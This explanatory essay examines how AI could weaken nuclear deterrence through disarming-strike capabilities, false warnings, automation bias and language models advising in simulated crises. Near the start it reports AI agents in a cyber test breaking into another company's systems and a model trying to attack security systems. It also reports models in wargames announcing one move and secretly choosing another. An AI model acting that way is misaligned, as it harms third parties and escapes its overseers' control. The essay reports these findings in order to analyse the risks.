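How alarming an intrusion is depends on how likely the government already thought an attack was. Suppose that a rival planning an attack would leave detectable traces in the network 90% of the time, and a rival that was only spying would do so 30% of the time. If the government thought there was a 1% chance of an imminent attack, finding traces should raise its estimate to about 3%. In a crisis, when it already thought the chance was 20%, the same traces should raise it to 43%. Officials who would treat an intrusion as routine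 espionage in a quiet year could therefore see it as a reason to launch first in a crisis.

Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt parts of NC3 in ways that look like an attack on the system's capabilities, and that the victim might blame the wrong country. American defence officials have called an attack on NC3 highly escalatory. They have also discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems. This would make misunderstandings more likely, because an intruder looking for information about ships or aircraft could end up in a network that also carries nuclear orders.

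AI agents could also cause an intrusion that no government ordered. In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI cyber test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested whether its models would attack surrounding security systems instead of working on an assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests simulating the original conditions, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If an American company's agent strayed into Russian or Chinese NC3, officials there would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

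Rivals could promise to stay out of each other's NC3. If this reduced the chance of finding traces of ordinary spying from 30% to 5%, then in crises with a 20% chance of attack, false scares would fall from 24% of cases to 4%. But each discovery would then be more frightening, because it should raise the estimated chance of attack from 20% to 82%. Such a promise would work better if the governments also had a trusted way to explain an intrusion within minutes.

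## The American nuclear lead of 1945 to 1962, and whether a temporary advantage gets used

If AI gave a state the means to disarm its rival, the state's leaders would still have to decide whether to attack. American leaders faced a version of that decision between 1945 and 1962, when the United States had first a monopoly on nuclear weapons and then a very large lead over the Soviet Union. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often compare those years with the possible arrival of superintelligence, then examines how good the comparison is.

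### The monopoly

The American monopoly lasted from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. Some American officers wanted to use it for a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that the idea reached the president. In December 1947 a board reviewing the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Harry Truman should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs and told him that the choice was political.

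Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended one in an interview, and the chief of the Air Force removed him from his post. Gentile attributes Truman's decision to the ideal that America should not attack first, and to doubts about whether Soviet threats against capitalism, or a Soviet bomb, would justify an attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that leaders also did not want another war and doubted the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. Truman later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile warns against reading too much into such memoirs, because American planners at the time were thinking more about how to win a war with the Soviet Union than how to deter one.

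There was also a military reason, which matters more for the comparison with AI: the planners did not think the bomb would win the war. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even strengthen it. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the war plan that followed. Planners expected Soviet armies to advance across Western Europe despite the bombing, and the Allies to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa as they had in 1944 and 1945. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, but it could retaliate by occupying America's allies.

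The monopoly did little to make Stalin compliant either. American diplomats hoped he would be more flexible after Hiroshima. At the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945 he was less flexible, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war and more stubborn in negotiations.

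The American advantage outlasted the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December. American intelligence tentatively expected it to have 100 bombs in 1953. The United States therefore had several more years when it could have attacked a nearly defenceless nuclear rival. It fought the Korean War during those years without using the bomb. Officials who studied using it found few good targets in Korea, feared a wider war if they bombed China, and knew their European allies were strongly opposed.

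American leaders also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Soviet test surprised even the people whose forecasts had been roughly right. A government that doesn't know when its advantage will end may act early for fear of losing it, or may wait and let it pass, as the Americans did in the 1940s.

### Fifty-five bombers

By 1961 the Soviet Union had a small number of nuclear weapons that could reach the United States. In June Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers until December to settle the status of Berlin, and in August East Germany began building the wall. The American plan for general war, SIOP-62, provided for 3,423 nuclear weapons. Launching the full force would have killed an estimated 54% of the Soviet population. The plan also covered targets in China and Eastern Europe.

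Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, thought no president would order such an attack because of a defeat on the road to Berlin. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) instead sketched a small surprise attack on the Soviet long-range forces. He counted 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 airfields from which the bombers would fly on to America, and two points at each of eight suspected missile sites. The 26 airfields could be hit an hour later, which left 62 points for the first wave. Of these, 21 were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the bombers on the way, which raised the number needed to 55.

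The bombers would spread out, cross the border at low altitude to avoid radar, and drop all their first bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen estimated that fewer than a million Soviet citizens would die, and perhaps not many more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and tell Khrushchev that it would spare his cities if he spared America's.

Kaysen acknowledged that several things could go wrong. There might be more missile sites than he had assumed, and the United States could then target only four of the eight. In a crisis the Soviet Union might move its bombers to other bases or put them in the air with bombs on board. Soviet missile submarines might be at sea. He called the 25% loss rate "quite arbitrary". Even if only a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, mostly because New York and Chicago were so large. He put the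 Soviet force at between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons, so an attack that destroyed 99.5% of it would still have left 5 to 10 megatons.

His paper also reports that SIOP-62's planners gave each aim point an average 87% chance of being hit by at least one weapon, and they usually assigned several. If the raid had done equally well, with independent failures, it would have missed about eight of its 62 first targets and had about an 11% chance of hitting all 16 missile aim points.

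Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to ask questions. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, reproduces several of the papers. On 20 September General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, told Kennedy that he doubted the intelligence estimate of about 20 Soviet missile launch pads. Power favoured striking first if general war was inevitable, but only after reconnaissance flights had located the key targets. The American Prospect (1994) cites an estimate of just four Soviet intercontinental missiles, so Power's fear of a larger hidden force was probably wrong, though nobody could prove that to him at the time.

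Kennedy also wanted to know how quickly the Soviet Union could launch. A week later he was told that cold, unfuelled missiles would take up to three hours, while fuelled missiles with alert crews would take five to ten minutes. The first and last bombs would have fallen 15 minutes apart, so alert crews at the sites hit last would have had time to fire. The raid was therefore most likely to work when the Soviet Union felt safe, but Kaysen had designed it for use during a war over Berlin.

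The Joint Chiefs defended their existing plan and tacitly rejected Kaysen's. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Historians differ on how close the administration came to adopting Kaysen's idea. Schwarz (2013) writes in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* that the administration "strongly considered" a first strike, whereas Burr says officials considered one briefly and Kennedy was more interested in avoiding nuclear war. The documents fit Burr's account better, since nobody turned Kaysen's sketch into a plan that crews could fly.

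### Superiority in the Cuban missile crisis

Four days after Khrushchev dropped the deadline, Kennedy had Roswell Gilpatric, a Pentagon official, give a speech describing American nuclear strength. Gilpatric hinted that the United States knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had. The following year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, from which shorter-range weapons could reach much of the United States. Schwarz argues that American superiority, along with the Jupiter missiles the United States had placed in Turkey, made Moscow suspect that Washington found a first strike attractive. If so, the American lead helped cause the Cuban missile crisis.

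Once the crisis had begun, Kennedy considered bombing the missiles in Cuba. This would have been far easier than attacking the Soviet Union, since the targets were few, in the open and close to Florida. On 21 October 1962 General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would have flown the mission, described a plan for hundreds of sorties on the first day but admitted that he couldn't guarantee destroying every missile. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. American officials did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear warheads. The troops might have used them if the United States had followed an air strike with an invasion.

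Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba, and people have argued ever since about whether American nuclear superiority made him do it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later wrote that the United States had about 5,000 long-range warheads to the Soviet Union's 300. He said that he and Kennedy were still deterred from considering a nuclear attack, because tens of Soviet weapons would have survived it. The argument that superiority mattered is that Khrushchev knew a nuclear war would have been far worse for his country than for America. The crisis can't settle the question, because the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba and Kennedy secretly promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

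### Does the bigger arsenal win?

Political scientists have tried to answer this question by comparing many crises. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states up to 2001. He looked at each pair of opponents from both sides, which gave him 52 observations, and counted a state as winning if it achieved its basic aims. States with more warheads than their opponent won a little over half the time, and states with fewer won less than a fifth. The difference remained after he controlled for factors such as conventional strength and how close the crisis was to each state's territory.

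Kroenig accepts that no leader wants a nuclear war. In his explanation, each side in a crisis raises the risk of one and hopes the other will give way first. A leader who expects to suffer less in a war can tolerate more risk and so tends to hold out longer.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They collected more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. Nuclear-armed states got their way about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for states without nuclear weapons. Statistical tests that allowed for the kinds of disputes each group got into still showed no nuclear advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for making demands because the target doesn't believe the threat, since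 the weapons are no use for seizing disputed territory and using them would badly damage the attacker's own interests.

Both findings could be right, since the two datasets measure different things. Kroenig compares larger and smaller arsenals, and in his data a state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare states with and without nuclear weapons, and count only successful demands for change as wins. A nuclear advantage might help a government keep what it has without helping it take anything from others.

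Kroenig's result also rests on less evidence than its 52 observations suggest. If one side of a pair wins, the other usually doesn't, and some crises supply several pairs, so the number of independent cases is closer to 20. The United States was the stronger side in many of them, but it also had more money, more allies and a better navy, which makes the effect of its nuclear advantage hard to isolate. The opposing evidence has a weakness too, because the data leave out any threat so convincing that the rival gives way before anyone states it.

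Neither dataset includes a state that could reliably disarm a nuclear rival, because there has never been one. If the balance of nerves decides crises, as Winter-Levy says nuclear theorists generally believe, it does so because both sides stand to lose their cities. A state that no longer faced that danger could act much more boldly than any government in Kroenig's sample.

### Three hundred warheads or five

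An attacker with very good AI might destroy most of a rival's weapons even if it could not disarm the rival completely. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours suggested to Winter-Levy that a government able to destroy 295 of a rival's 300 warheads might see its choices differently, because an attack with five warheads is very different from one with 300.

Winter-Levy says most academics who study the question think a government is deterred as long as a handful of warheads would get through. In their view, a better ratio of losses has no practical value, and seeking one only frightens the rival. The other school, which American governments have long followed, holds that losing two cities is vastly better than losing 20. Its supporters add that a country able to limit its losses can make more believable threats, which helps protect its allies.

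The first few warheads do most of the damage. Kaysen said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that adding weapons brings diminishing returns once the big cities have been hit. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. In many countries, the second-largest city has roughly half the population of the largest, the third-largest has about a third, and so on. Suppose the largest city has 8 million people, and each warhead hits a different city and kills half its population.

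| Warheads that arrive | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million |
| 2 | 6 million |
| 5 | 9 million |
| 20 | 14 million |
| 100 | 21 million |
| 300 | 25 million |

Stopping 295 of 300 warheads, more than 98% of the attack, prevents only 64% of the deaths. Supporters of damage limitation can cite the 16 million people saved, and opponents can cite the 9 million still killed. The model ignores fallout, fires and hunger, and including them would probably widen the gap in deaths between the full attack and the five-warhead one.

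Accepting nine million deaths to attack a rival would make little sense if the rival had no plans to attack, but it could make sense if leaders thought war was coming anyway. On these figures, and counting only its own dead, a government would lose fewer people by striking first if it put the chance of a full enemy attack above 36% (9 divided by 25). If there were also a one in five chance that the strike went badly and 100 warheads survived, the threshold would rise to 46%. Kaysen made the same point in 1961, when he wrote that the choice might be between his raid and SIOP-62, rather than between his raid and doing nothing.

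This is also the best argument against pursuing damage limitation. A capability that would save millions of lives in a war could make the war more likely, because the rival can make the same calculation and knows that in a bad enough crisis the other side would have a reason to attack. The rival then has a reason to fire early.

### How long a window would stay open

According to Winter-Levy, AI opens a window of vulnerability when a country turns progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rival can adapt. This can happen because AI is improving very quickly or because the rival's bureaucracy is slow, as the Soviet navy was in protecting its missile submarines.

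A rival can't start adapting until it notices that something has changed. Winter-Levy points out that better analysis of data a country already collects could be almost invisible from outside, because the satellites and listening posts stay the same and only the software changes. New sensors across the ocean or thousands of interceptors would be hard to miss. The table below compares two imaginary programmes that start at the same time.

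| | New software for existing data | Ocean-wide sensor network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker can use it after | 12 months | 36 months |
| Rival notices after | 18 months | 6 months |
| Rival then needs | 6 months | 24 months |
| Countermeasures ready after | 24 months | 30 months |
| Window | 12 months | None |

The software gives the attacker a year's advantage even though the remedy is quick, while the network gives it none because the rival is ready before the network is. But if AI cut construction to 12 months, the network would also give the attacker an advantage, lasting 18 months. The rival would see the network being built but would not have time to prepare before it was finished.

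A rival that cannot tell whether its forces are temporarily vulnerable can protect itself by assuming they might be. It can vary its routes, build decoys and move its launchers more often, even without evidence that anyone is tracking them. But taking these precautions all the time will wear out its crews and vehicles, and more movement means more accidents.

A secret advantage has limited political value. To threaten a rival with it, a government has to reveal it, and the rival can then start putting up nets and dispersing its launchers. A government that keeps the secret can use the advantage only for a surprise attack or to give its own leaders more confidence in a crisis. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s was public knowledge, so the United States could have used it for threats, and Stalin responded by urgently working to build his own bomb and strengthening his air defences.

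The attacker's own military organisation would also slow it down. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucratic change to take much longer than a technical breakthrough, even in a very fast takeoff. This lag should shorten any period of advantage that software creates. It offers less protection if the AI does most of the planning and the armed forces only have to aim existing missiles at new coordinates.

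### Pimpale's argument about cost

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks the danger comes mainly from cheap hardware. His paper *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) lists six requirements for a disarming strike. The attacker must prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against nuclear use. He argues that none of these is physically impossible and that the cost of doing them all has protected deterrence so far.

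Pimpale expresses this as a cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to cancel it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the defence wins. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. He assumes only AI that can do most engineering and office work, not superintelligence or better robots.

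His own figures support a smaller saving. In the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28% to 48% of spending, administration and sales took 21% to 22%, and making and launching products took the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI made the first two free, total costs would fall two- or threefold. A $10 million interceptor would then cost $3 million to $5 million, which is still more than the missile costs. A tenfold reduction would also require the cost of making and launching to fall by roughly 70% to 80%.

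Pimpale has a partial answer, because AI would also reduce what suppliers charge. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing spread over few units. Similar savings throughout the supply chain might cut costs by a factor of ten, but two companies' accounts aren't enough to show that they would.

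Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, describes the attack he considers most feasible. It would come without warning in peacetime, when the rival's mobile launchers are in their garrisons, its bombers are on the ground and only a few of its submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would arrive in under ten minutes, before leaders could assess the warning and order retaliation. Perhaps 100,000 interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that the surviving forces launched. Accurate, very small warheads might keep deaths in the tens of thousands, which Pimpale thinks would make the attack easier for a government to consider.

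Like Kaysen's plan, this one depends on surprise. But Kaysen's bombers already existed, and nobody could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit unnoticed. A rival that saw them going up could disperse its forces, and the attack would no longer be easy. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise some weapons as ordinary satellites, or build openly and hope that the rival would surrender without a fight. He concedes that building openly would prompt the rival to develop countermeasures, but he expects the country with better AI to improve its own systems faster.

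Time is a second difficulty. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build the system after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He acknowledges that physical tests set a lower limit. If a ten-year programme includes two years of flight tests and construction that can't be hurried, it will take at least two years however fast the engineers work. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the gap stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the system was complete, and could use it to design countermeasures. Pimpale expects the gap to widen as governments impose secrecy and AI speeds up its own development, but his argument is persuasive only if it widens a great deal.

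He says a lagging country could build more missiles, though it might pay more for each one than the leader paid to counter it. It could try to slow the leader's AI, which has serious dangers of its own. Or it could propose a treaty, but the leader would have little reason to sign away an advantage. He says treaties have worked when both sides gave something up.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

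James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that nobody could realistically test a perfect missile defence, and that the same objection applies to a disarming strike. A state can practise following one submarine or hit a target in a desert, but it can't practise the whole attack.

Even if it could, the attacker would need about 300 full rehearsals in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure was below 1%. It will have had none, so it has to rely on tests of the separate parts and on simulations. An AI could run a simulation a million times, but every run would repeat any mistake in the simulation's model of the rival.

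Leaders have used untested weapons before. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. If it had been a dud, the United States would have lost one bomb, whereas it could lose several cities if a disarming strike failed. Retaliation is untested too, since no country has launched a large nuclear salvo. But this uncertainty mostly hurts the attacker, because nearly every part of its plan has to work, while the defender needs only a few working missiles to retaliate.

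Lalwani's imagined president, told that an AI has located every Chinese weapon, might ask about the AI's record. The US Navy could test it by hiding its own submarines and checking whether the AI found them. The president would want about 3,000 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the AI meets the one-in-1,000 failure rate needed against 100 launchers. Even then, the president would know only how well the AI finds American submarines, or Chinese launchers on ordinary days.

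Kennedy's experience suggests that the president would be right to hesitate. His generals disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and they couldn't promise to destroy a few dozen in Cuba. An AI could be a better analyst than any of them and still be unable to supply the missing evidence. It might also make the decision harder to question. Kennedy and his other advisers could weigh Power's reasons for doubting the intelligence estimate, but few officials could check an AI's argument built from years of sensor data.

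These doubts do most to deter leaders from a surprise attack in peacetime, when they can always wait. They matter less if leaders believe the rival is about to fire, because waiting then looks dangerous too. An untested plan with a 70% chance of success might then tempt a government that would never have considered it a month earlier.

Leaders might also rely on such a plan without ever carrying it out. A contributor to the online discussion of *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* thinks an AI advantage is more likely to lead to reckless bargaining than to a deliberate nuclear attack, with governments seizing resources or making demands they would once have thought too dangerous. Kroenig's findings partly support this fear, since in his account leaders who expect to suffer less in a war accept more risk of one. The risk would be greatest if the leader's confidence came from a secret capability,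 because a rival unaware of it would have no reason to back down.

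## AI in nuclear warning and crisis decisions

A nuclear war could also start by mistake, even if both sides can still retaliate. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided it was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. As Messmer explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

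Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested. Neither consideration was in the satellite data. The system could compare sensor readings with the expected pattern of a launch, but it couldn't assess whether such an attack made sense.

Mutual assured destruction gives leaders a strong reason not to attack, but it may not deter them if they believe enemy missiles are already on the way.

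### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, or about one in 365,000 on any given day. Suppose also that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days, it would detect about three real attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 2.6%, even though the system is right on 99.99% of days without an attack.

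If AI cut the number of false alarms tenfold, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 21%. An alarm would be more likely true than false only if false alarms were rarer than attacks, which means fewer than one in 1,000 years. Officials could not confirm such a low rate from experience. After 30 years without a false alarm, they could be 95% confident only that false alarms happen less than about once a decade.

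A second sensor helps much more. If two independent systems with these error rates both report an attack, the chance that it is real is 99.6%. This is why American officers look for agreement between satellites and radars. AI could weaken this safeguard if the same software interpreted data from both, because both could then make the same mistake. If a false alarm in one system came with a false alarm in the other one time in ten, the chance that an attack reported by both was real would fall to 21%.

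An alarm is more believable in a crisis. If leaders already thought there was a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that day, a single alarm would raise it to 91%. But this assumes that the system makes no more mistakes in a crisis than in peacetime, and Messmer points out that there is very little data from nuclear crises on which to train an AI. If unusual military activity raised the false-alarm rate to one day in 100, the same alarm would mean a 9% chance of attack, and an officer who didn't know the crisis error rate couldn't tell which figure was right.

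The same calculation can include Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles. If one in 100 real attacks began with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms showed so few, seeing only five would cut the probability of a real attack from 91% to about 17%. Engineers could program this rule into a warning system, but the system would then also classify a small attack meant to kill the country's leaders as a false alarm.

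### Trusting the system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries under human supervision shot down several friendly aircraft. Israel's Lavender software, which identifies targets, reportedly has a high error rate and leaves its operators too little time to check its recommendations. Messmer cites both cases to show that human supervisors don't always catch a machine's mistakes.

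Neural networks make warnings harder to check because even their designers often can't explain how a network reached a particular answer. Petrov knew enough about his system to distrust it, but an officer whose screen shows a 97% probability of attack may not know whether that figure accounts for how rare attacks are.

Better software can make people less careful. In the example above, a false alarm occurs about once every 27 years, so many officers would never see one and would have no practice in rejecting it. Suppose officers catch 90% of false alarms. If new software halved false alarms, but officers trusted it so much that they caught only 50% of them, two and a half times as many would get past them as before.

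### Less time to decide

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI is shortening the time leaders have to respond. They traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, some of which use AI to navigate and manoeuvre, can get much closer before sensors detect them, which could leave less than ten minutes. The argument is more convincing for radar than for satellites, which can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches the weapon. A country with good warning satellites would know about the launch, but perhaps not the target.

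AI could also give leaders more time. In the earlier example of a 30-minute missile flight, officers took eight minutes to assess the attack and reach the president, who had six minutes to decide. If AI helped the officers do this in two minutes, the president could have 12.

But faster analysis can also make a mistaken launch possible. Suppose the warning comes 12 minutes before impact. In the earlier example, detection, assessment and launch took 15 minutes, so the government could not fire in time and would have to rely on weapons that survived the attack. Faster assessment would cut the total to nine minutes, leaving the president three minutes to decide whether to launch. If the alarm were false, the slower system would have prevented a war.

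People also decide badly under such pressure. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis and later dropped them.

### Automated forces fighting each other

A conventional war between automated forces could escalate before leaders understood what was happening. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, using AI to help track and select them. AI Frontiers cites a military analysis that used the term "90-second war" for the cycle of finding and attacking targets.

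If each side's system answered every attack with 20% more force, the attacks would be about ten times as large after 13 exchanges. That would take almost two weeks at one exchange a day, which would give leaders time to negotiate, but only about 20 minutes at one every 90 seconds. The speed is dangerous only because each response is larger than the last. If each response were 10% smaller, faster exchanges would make the fighting die down sooner.

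Such a conflict could become nuclear if automated strikes hit radars or command posts that also served nuclear forces, or if one side's army collapsed so fast that its leaders saw nuclear weapons as their only option. Militaries keep their AI secret, so opposing systems may first interact in a real battle. Commanders could require human approval before a system attacked new kinds of targets, but the delay would put them at a disadvantage if the enemy didn't wait.

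### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they advise or lead a country in a simulated crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one model at a time played eight countries for 14 turns. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with no conflict, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

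GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. Because each game contained hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game in the scenario with no initial conflict. A version of GPT-4 without safety training, which once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it," chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time.

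Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a longer contest. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games across seven scenarios. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

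At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred in only three. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game randomly escalated some nuclear actions to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. But Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them. One of those scenarios included a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

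The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a threat to destroy cities counted in full only after either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model could destroy its opponent's cities and win. The game is therefore a poor test of how the models would behave under mutual assured destruction.

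Two other studies tested GPT-5.2 under very different rules. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for a single move against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Under its rules, launching always won and the opponent could not retaliate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 expert-written crisis scenarios and asked them to choose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

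| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a whole game | 64% of games (tactical use) |
| Touchent | Make one move against an opponent unable to retaliate | At least 93% of answers in every version |

Part of the difference comes from counting the games that involve nuclear use rather than the individual answers that do. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the difference probably comes more from the rules and scenarios than from any fixed attitude to nuclear weapons.

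Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of Touchent's English tests but 17% of the Japanese ones. When it was winning, it launched in 40% of the English tests. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised this rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese barely changed it, at 37%.

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer each time in only 43% of the crisis cases. In 24%, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks a model only once would not know how much its advice varies. On average, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

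### Whether the simulations matter

AI Frontiers argues that studies like Payne's focus on handing nuclear decisions to AI, which no government is likely to do. It says political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian rulers would be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Nuclear war plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance, so armed forces have less use for AI there than in a fast-moving conventional war.

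These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot will ever control nuclear weapons, but they are less convincing as reasons to doubt that AI will advise the people who do. A president who never asks an AI whether to launch might still read an intelligence summary written by one, or choose from options it helped prepare. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials could come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought. The studies can show that such advice might be unstable, but not how much officials would rely on it.

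It is also unclear whether the models are more aggressive than people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Some models were more aggressive than others, and their aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to list the players' decisions. The simulation had no nuclear options.

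Rivera's team says that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but it did not test human players in its own scenarios, and neither did Payne or Jensen's team. Without that comparison, the 95% figure can't show that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. People might also use them more readily in a game that rewards escalation, where nobody dies, than in a real crisis.

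### How AI could prevent mistakes

AI might have prevented the 1983 false alarm, since a system trained on enough examples of sunlight reflecting off clouds could learn to ignore such reflections. But the next false alarm may have a different cause, as in 1995, when a scientific rocket launched from Norway triggered one.

A government could reduce this problem by using AI to question alarms but never to raise them. If the AI dismissed 90% of false alarms, the rate in the earlier example would fall from one every 27 years to one every 270. It might also dismiss 5% of real attacks, which would be a serious risk for a country that relied on launching its missiles before they were hit, but a much smaller one for a country whose submarines could retaliate days later.

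AI could also help outside the warning system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could make nuclear forces safer and more reliable, improve planning and maintenance, and strengthen human oversight. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that human-level AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that lead people to misjudge a rival. But they warn that it could overlook things people grasp intuitively, and that adversaries could manipulate it.

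Payne's games give some evidence on misjudgement, because the models had to predict each other's moves. The games scored actions from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). Depending on the model, 51% to 66% of predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's choice, but 6% to 11% were at least 200 points too low. A model can also identify a danger and still give its government the wrong forecast. Gemini once warned that GPT-5.2 might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike behind empty threats, then predicted only a threat against its forces. GPT-5.2 chose to prepare a strategic strike and give a final warning, and one of the game's random accidents turned this into all-out nuclear war.

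### What governments have promised

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Messmer and AI Frontiers both describe this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions. The wording is narrower, because a leader who follows an AI's advice still makes the decision.

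American law leaves a similar gap. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle covers how the forces carry out the president's decision, but not how the president reaches it.

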